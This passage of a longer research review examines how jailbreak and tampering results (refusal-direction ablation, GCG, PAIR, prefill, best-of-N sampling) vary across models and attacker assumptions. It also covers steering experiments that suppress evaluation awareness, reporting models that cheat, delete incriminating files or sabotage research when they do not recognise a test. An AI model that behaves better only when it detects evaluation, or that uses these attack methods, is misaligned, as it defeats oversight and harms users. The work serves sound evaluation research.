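All the models in both experiments descend from Llama-3 8B. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show why that may be a problem. They started with 75 small models that other researchers had trained from scratch, three on each of 25 datasets. They made two copies of each model and gave all 150 the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples between copies. They then tested all 150 on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

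For each pair of models, they compared how often each prompt got past the refusals:

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Nearly the same jailbreaks worked on models from the same pretraining run. Training a new model on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as training one on different data.

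The ranking of attacks changed too. The team used 91 jailbreak templates, each of which can wrap many different requests. The best template on one model was also the best on another model from the same run 67% of the time, but only 27% of the time on a model from a separate run with the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed in 2.2% of comparisons within a run and 25.3% across runs.

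Chang and colleagues did not tamper with any models, and the models they studied have at most a billion parameters. The 65 unlearned models were also produced with eight different unlearning methods, so they differ from each other more than two models with the same safety training do. Still, relationships between attacks that look stable among models derived from one original may not hold for models derived from another.

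Coalson and Hong attacked five chat models from four families before adding any defence. Calculated from their published success rates, the correlation between GCG and PAIR across those models is only about 0.08. Five models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but this is far weaker than the close agreement among the input-space attacks on Llama-3 8B's descendants. If one prompt attack's success doesn't reliably predict another's across model families, a tampering attack's success may not predict a prompt attack's either.

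### Evidence about ablation itself

None of the six tampering attacks in the 65-model study was ablation, which deletes a previously measured direction. The nearest attack changed activations at layer 5, but the team optimised that change to bring back biology answers.

Brugere and colleagues nevertheless cite the study's claim about conservative estimates to explain why they tested their defence with ablation-type edits and prefill. They did not test it with fine-tuning, the attack that the claim is about.

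Better evidence comes from the success rates that Yu and colleagues published for ReFAT and rival defences. They cover 15 versions of Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, with the same requests and judges for every attack. Yu's team did not report correlations between attacks, but the published rates give these:

| Attacks | Correlation across 15 models |
|---|---|
| Ablation and GCG | 0.71 |
| Ablation and PAIR | 0.75 |
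| GCG and PAIR | 0.73 |

Failure under ablation predicted failure under each prompt attack, GCG and PAIR, about as well as the two attacks predicted each other. The three ReFAT models might distort the figures because their training used ablation, but without them ablation still correlates at about 0.67 with each attack. This is the most favourable evidence for using ablation to predict failure under prompt attacks.

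This smaller study has the same weakness as the larger one, because its 15 models are versions of only three and so are not independent. Much of the agreement between ablation and GCG comes from the undefended Mistral and Gemma, which failed badly under both. The correlation would help identify a model with hardly any protection, but a few prompts would easily do that too.

Ablation results can be misleading when the choice is between two defended models. Ablation succeeded on 44.2% of requests to a Gemma 7B with extra refusal training and on 64.4% of requests to one trained against perturbed embeddings. The order reversed under GCG, a prompt attack, which succeeded on 54.7% of requests to the first model and 14.9% to the second.

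The correlation can also depend on details of the test, such as the system prompt. Across the five models for which Arditi and colleagues report both attacks, ablation and GCG correlate at about 0.98 when every model has its default system prompt, but at only about 0.49 when the ablation attacker leaves it out. The five models come from only two families, Llama 2 and Qwen. The system prompt made the Llama models much more resistant to ablation, which happened to match their resistance to GCG.

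Kuo and colleagues found that ablation and prefill can even move in opposite directions as models grow. These are the success rates on one benchmark, in per cent:

| Llama model | Abliteration | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, no added defence | 59 | 37 |
| 8B, no added defence | 85 | 20 |
| 3B, with SEAM | 41 | 20 |
| 8B, with SEAM | 73 | 6 |

The larger models appeared less safe under abliteration but safer under prefill. Part of the rise under abliteration may come from extra attempts, because the team counted a request as a success if any single-layer edit worked, and models with more layers allowed more edits. Prefill got one attempt with a fixed opening, and a better opening might have reduced the difference.

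### Has anyone repeated the result?

There still seems to be no direct replication that tests many base models under both tampering and prompts. The largest tampering study since, by Hossain and colleagues (including Casper), searched 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, but its main experiments include no prompt attacks to compare with the tampering results.

Their results point to a problem for any replication, because tampering left undefended models of similar size with nearly the same harmfulness score. They scored harmful replies from 0 to 1 and excluded attacks that removed more than a tenth of a model's score on a knowledge test. The most damaging attack still scored above 0.74 on every model. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scores after this attack ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90. Two versions of Mistral 7B that had scored 0.31 and 0.64 before tampering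 both ended up in that range.

If a test gives almost every model the same score, it can't predict which will resist prompts better. The strongest tampering attacks are right for estimating what someone with the weights could do, but milder ones may be more useful for comparing hosted models. This fits the 65-model study, where pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text were the most consistent predictors.

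A broader test could build on the work of Chang and colleagues, who have released the weights of their safety-trained models and a record of which replies to each prompt were refusals. Another team could ablate and fine-tune the models from all 75 pretraining runs and compare the results with that record, although models this small might not behave like the ones that companies deploy.

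## How the choice of attacker changes an evaluation's verdict

The ranking of two defences can reverse when an evaluator assumes a different attacker, even if the models, requests and judges stay the same. This happens in Yu and colleagues' results for two versions of Llama-3 8B, one with latent adversarial training (LAT) and the other with continuous adversarial training (CAT).

### One comparison, several winners

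These are the attack success rates for the two versions, in per cent:

| What the attacker does | LAT | CAT | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types the harmful request as it is | 3.25 | 7.39 | LAT |
| Pastes in a human-written jailbreak | 6.27 | 7.98 | LAT |
| Runs AutoDAN | 0.10 | 0.77 | LAT |
| Runs GCG | 9.06 | 11.8 | LAT |
| Runs PAIR | 20.7 | 16.1 | CAT |
| Ablates the refusal direction | 45.0 | 36.5 | CAT |

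A company that expects people to paste in well-known jailbreaks should prefer LAT. A company that judges each version by the most successful of the four input-space attacks should prefer CAT, because PAIR is the most successful attack on both versions and succeeds less often on CAT. CAT also does better under ablation, although a 36.5% attack success rate is still high for a model that anyone can download.

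A plausible-case score depends on how common each attack is. Suppose that 90% of attackers paste in human-written jailbreaks and 10% use PAIR. These weights are invented to illustrate the calculation:

LAT: (0.9 × 6.27) + (0.1 × 20.7) = 7.7%

CAT: (0.9 × 7.98) + (0.1 × 16.1) = 8.8%

LAT is ahead again, and it stays ahead until about 27% of attackers use PAIR. If those attackers ablate the model instead, CAT overtakes LAT at about 17%. An evaluator who can't estimate these shares precisely may still be able to tell which side of the threshold a deployment falls on. For example, a hosted model would fall below the 17% threshold because its customers can't ablate it.

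The worst-case verdict in favor of CAT is less certain than it looks. In the worst case, the attacker picks the best attack for each request, but the rates of 16.1% for CAT and 20.7% for LAT are for PAIR alone. The failure rate under the best choice of attack is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of all four. It therefore lies between 16% and 37% for CAT, and between 21% and 36% for LAT. LAT could still be the safer version, and only results for individual requests would show which one is.

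Some of the differences are also small. Yu and colleagues used 400 requests, so the gap between the two versions on human-written jailbreaks is about seven requests, which could easily be due to chance. The gap under ablation is about 34 requests, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Another team trained the LAT model, so the table is better evidence about these two particular models than about the two methods.

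### What jailbreak benchmarks assume

The ordinary Llama-3 8B complied with 10.4% of plain harmful requests but only 7.13% of those inside human-written jailbreaks, so an attacker would have done better to ask directly. Some larger models showed the same pattern in a recent benchmark.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who sends a single text prompt and reads the reply. (MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.) The attacker cannot see the weights, activations or system prompt, and cannot continue the conversation. The benchmark also excludes fine-tuning, weight edits and models that use tools.

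The team chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They sent each request as it was and again after rewriting it with known jailbreak techniques, then calculated:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies to jailbreak prompts

Across eight systems, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on jailbreak prompts, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, which implies that it averaged roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreak prompts than to the plain requests.

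Maple and colleagues don't take these negative gaps as proof of robustness. A model may fail to understand a rewritten request, or may refuse because it recognises the style of a jailbreak. The judge may also make different mistakes on plain and rewritten requests. A real attacker whose jailbreak fails can go back to the plain request. A score that counted an attack as successful if either version worked would describe that attacker better, and it could never fall below the success rate for plain requests.

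The results apply to people who use these models through somebody else's service. All eight models are open-weight, so the results may greatly understate what someone could do with a downloaded copy. The smaller models, which had the largest gaps, are also the easiest for an individual to run and edit.

*SoK*, a survey by Xu and colleagues, excludes prefill and fine-tuning but assumes the attacker can use a model's parameters and gradients to write a better prompt. Someone who has the weights has no reason to forgo the excluded methods. The assumption is still useful for finding the worst prompts a model might face, since someone could discover them on a copy of the model and share them with people who have only chat access. Only six of the 34 attacks the survey lists require access to the target model's internals.

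These assumptions are reasonable for studying prompts, but they describe a far weaker attacker than the one in OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Good scores on the MLCommons benchmark and on OpenAI's test would therefore support very different decisions.

### Effort without extra access

Two attackers with the same access can also produce different verdicts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, none succeeded. They then asked for 100 replies to each request, with the same wording and the ordinary amount of randomness in the model's word choice. A judge that looked for specific and convincing answers counted at least one reply as a success for 50% of the requests.

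An attacker could do this by pressing the regenerate button. The 50% is probably somewhat too high, because picking the best of 100 replies also picks out the judge's mistakes, and some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. But a test that allows one reply per request would have given this model a perfect score.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. On another model, Vicuna 7B, the team compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 replies and DeepInception could collect one. When each could collect up to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. For the second comparison, the team also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

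The definition of success mattered even more for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its average success rate across three models was 96.0% when the team counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under the stricter judge. Many of Vicuna's replies only translated the request back into English. Such replies are useless to an attacker who wants instructions, so the stricter judge better measures that attacker's success.

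### Matching the misuser

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code asks them to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers realistically could. They must use state-of-the-art methods, which can include fine-tuning as well as careful prompting, and test the model with tools like those it will have in use.

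This rule is sensible, and its answer depends on the release. For a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune, an evaluator can concentrate on prompts, provided the test allows as many attempts as a determined customer could make. For an open-weight model, the relevant misusers can fine-tune and ablate, so testing only with prompts would not be enough. The evaluator must still decide who the relevant misusers are, and a developer has an obvious incentive to assume they are weak.

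Under the code, developers should also reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. This calls for a different use of internal edits, with no attacker involved.

### Editing out the recognition of a test

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, using "aware" loosely to mean that the model's text or activations represent the situation as a test. If recognising the test improves the model's behaviour, the model will look safer in the test than it is in ordinary use.

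One remedy is to use steering to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. Mathematically this resembles an attack on refusals, but the edited model is meant to represent the same model in ordinary deployment. The edit therefore has to make the model behave as it would if it took the situation to be real, and it matters little that almost surely no prompt could produce exactly the edited state.

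Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety testing report released with the model, describes such an experiment. Anthropic steered the model away from 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The company made the other four from pairs of short prompts. For example, it took the activation for a statement that the AI was being tested and subtracted the activation for a statement that it was talking to a user.

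The main test used 100 invented situations that gave the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself before an inspection. Anthropic also tried scenarios about sabotaging research and committing financial crimes:

| Scenarios | Unedited model said it was a test | Unedited model misbehaved | Highest rate after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances for misconduct | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
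| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The most effective vectors produced the highest rate in the first row. Most others produced misconduct in 1% to 5% of the scenarios or in none. Even the highest rate was below that of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any edit. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time.

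As a control, Anthropic also suppressed ten random features with vectors of the same length. The model mentioned testing somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so a strong disturbance alone isn't enough to cause misconduct. This control works well for the autoencoder features but less well for the four vectors made from prompts, because Anthropic did not adjust those to the same length.

In one scenario, the unedited model refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. The model deleted them when one of the prompt-based vectors was suppressed. This suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. However, the edited model also skipped the reasoning that usually comes before such a decision, and Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may have damaged the model's ability to reason.

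### What later system cards report

Anthropic used the method again in 2026. Its February card for Claude Opus 4.6 and its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview both have sections on suppressing evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the April results, the edits made Mythos Preview more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

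In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the November card for Mythos 5.2 for including little on whether that recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

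The objection is good, because a reader can't work out how to correct a test result from a count of affected transcripts. Recognition might have changed the wording of a refusal in many of those transcripts and the decision in very few. It might also have hidden serious misconduct.

Researchers can read activations without editing them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so the team could not check the descriptions against them, and some descriptions contained false details.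 Reading activations also cannot show what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test.

Another way to measure the effect is to change the prompt instead of the model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

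This is fairly direct evidence that Fable 5.2 behaves better when told about a test, at least on that task, and damage from an edit can't explain the difference. The method only works in one direction, though, because an evaluator can add a sentence about testing but can't write one that reliably convinces a model that an artificial situation is real.

### Does the edit also weaken safety?

If a vector carries some information about ethics or refusal as well as testing, suppressing it will weaken both. Suppose that e is the direction for recognising a test, r̂ is the refusal direction, and the two are at right angles. An evaluator might unknowingly use this vector:

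v = 0.8e + 0.6r̂

Subtracting 5v removes 4 units along e and 3 along r̂. The model might then misbehave because the edit weakened its refusals, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had been behaving well only because it was being tested.

Anthropic raised this possibility for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule it out. Anthropic thought it was unlikely, because the prompts used to produce its vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour and its features don't seem to represent ethics. This argument is weaker for some features, such as one labelled "rationalism and AI safety", which is hard to separate from good conduct in an AI model.

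The pattern of misbehaviour also does not settle the question. In longer tests, where another model played the user over many turns, the edits mostly made Sonnet 4.5 go along with harmful instructions. It did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. *Evaluation Awareness* describes much the same pattern for Mythos Preview. A model that had merely stopped suspecting a test might act this way, but so would one with weaker refusals.

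Some evidence supports Anthropic's view. If an edit damaged the model's ethics directly, it should cause misconduct even where the model had not recognised a test. In the financial crime scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned testing, and none of the edits made it misbehave. This is close to the right control, though the model may have recognised more tests than it mentioned, and the scenarios may have given it little reason to misbehave.

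Results from other models are mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found a direction for test awareness in three open models and edited the weights to weaken or strengthen it. They then gave each model 150 harmful tasks that named real institutions, such as forging a transcript from a well-known university. The table shows how often the models carried out the task, in per cent:

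| Model | Unedited | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |

Weakening test awareness reduced compliance in two of the three models, whereas an edit that simply weakened safety features should have increased it in all three. These two models seem to comply more readily when a task appears to have no real consequences. Unedited QwQ, for example, carried out 69.7% of the tasks when the institutions named in them were invented. A model like this looks less safe when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use.

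Qwen3 is the doubtful case. Its compliance doubled when Abdelnabi and Salem weakened its test awareness, which would be expected if awareness had been holding back harmful behaviour. But compliance also rose slightly when they strengthened awareness, and the settings for weakening went up to five times as high as those for strengthening. The comparison doesn't include a random edit of the same size, which would have helped to separate the effect of awareness from general damage to the model.

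*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* provides clearer evidence that the choice of vector matters. The study tried four kinds of vector from Anthropic's cards on the open model Kimi K2.5. Only the one contrasting fiction with reality changed the model's awareness of being tested, and it also changed harmfulness. A new vector shifted awareness in both directions while reducing harm at every strength, so a model can become less aware of a test without becoming more harmful. The fiction vector was also one of the two with the broadest effects in Anthropic's longer tests of Sonnet 4.5, so some of the extra misbehaviour there may have come from the vector's own effect on harmfulness rather than from lower awareness. However, vectors can work differently in different models, and most of Anthropic's did not transfer to Kimi.

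An evaluator who knows the refusal direction can run a more direct check by removing it from the vector before steering:

v′ = v − r̂(r̂ᵀv)

In the example above, this leaves 0.8e. If the model still misbehaves when the evaluator subtracts v′, the overlap with r̂ was not the cause. The check is incomplete because a model may have several refusal directions and a change along e may affect refusal in later layers.

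### A model with a known answer

Nobody knows how an ordinary model would have behaved if it had mistaken the test for deployment, so nobody can check whether the edit reproduced that behaviour. Hua and colleagues solved this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026) by building a model whose deployment behaviour they knew.

Researchers studied a harmless behavior, writing type hints, which are optional labels in Python code for the kind of data a program expects. They first trained a model on documents saying that it wrote type hints during tests but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always meant a test. Then they trained it to write type hints in test settings. The finished model wrote them more often in tests than in deployment.

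The team made a steering vector from the original model, before this training. When they applied it to the finished model, the model acted as it did in deployment, even with the cue present. The vector worked even though making it required no knowledge of the habit it was meant to reveal, which an evaluator would also lack with a new model.

Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so weakened refusals can't explain this result. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that the vector leaves refusals intact. The experiment also tested only one model, with an artificial habit. A model that learned to recognise tests during ordinary training might represent them in a more scattered way, so one vector might remove only part of that recognition.

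An edit of this kind therefore overstates misconduct if it weakens safety features, and understates it if the model still recognises the test afterwards. The 8–9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a reason to distrust a score of zero, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge whether a result applies to a particular attacker only if the evaluator describes the test in enough detail. These points can each change the verdict:

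| Point | What the evaluator should state |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the attacker can write the start of a reply, fine-tune the model or edit it, and who controls the system prompt |
| Effort | How many replies the attacker can collect per request, at what cost, and whether the attack adapts to the defence |
| Edit | How the evaluator found the direction, where and how strongly the edit applies, and how results vary with strength |
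| Controls | What random edits of the same size do, how the edit affects harmless tasks, and what it does where the targeted feature is already inactive |
| Deployment | Whether the result is about a hosted service with filters, a bare hosted model, a downloadable model or ordinary use without an attacker |

Anthropic set the strength of its edits by trial and error, aiming for a visible effect without garbled text, and used a weaker setting for the longer tests. A result at one setting can't show whether misconduct rises steadily as recognition fades or appears only when the model is close to breaking down.

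Evaluators should also publish the outcome of every attack on every request where it is safe. Readers could then use their own estimates of who attacks a given deployment, and calculate the worst case exactly instead of guessing within a range as wide as 16% to 37%. The harmful replies can stay private, because the calculation uses only which attempts succeeded.
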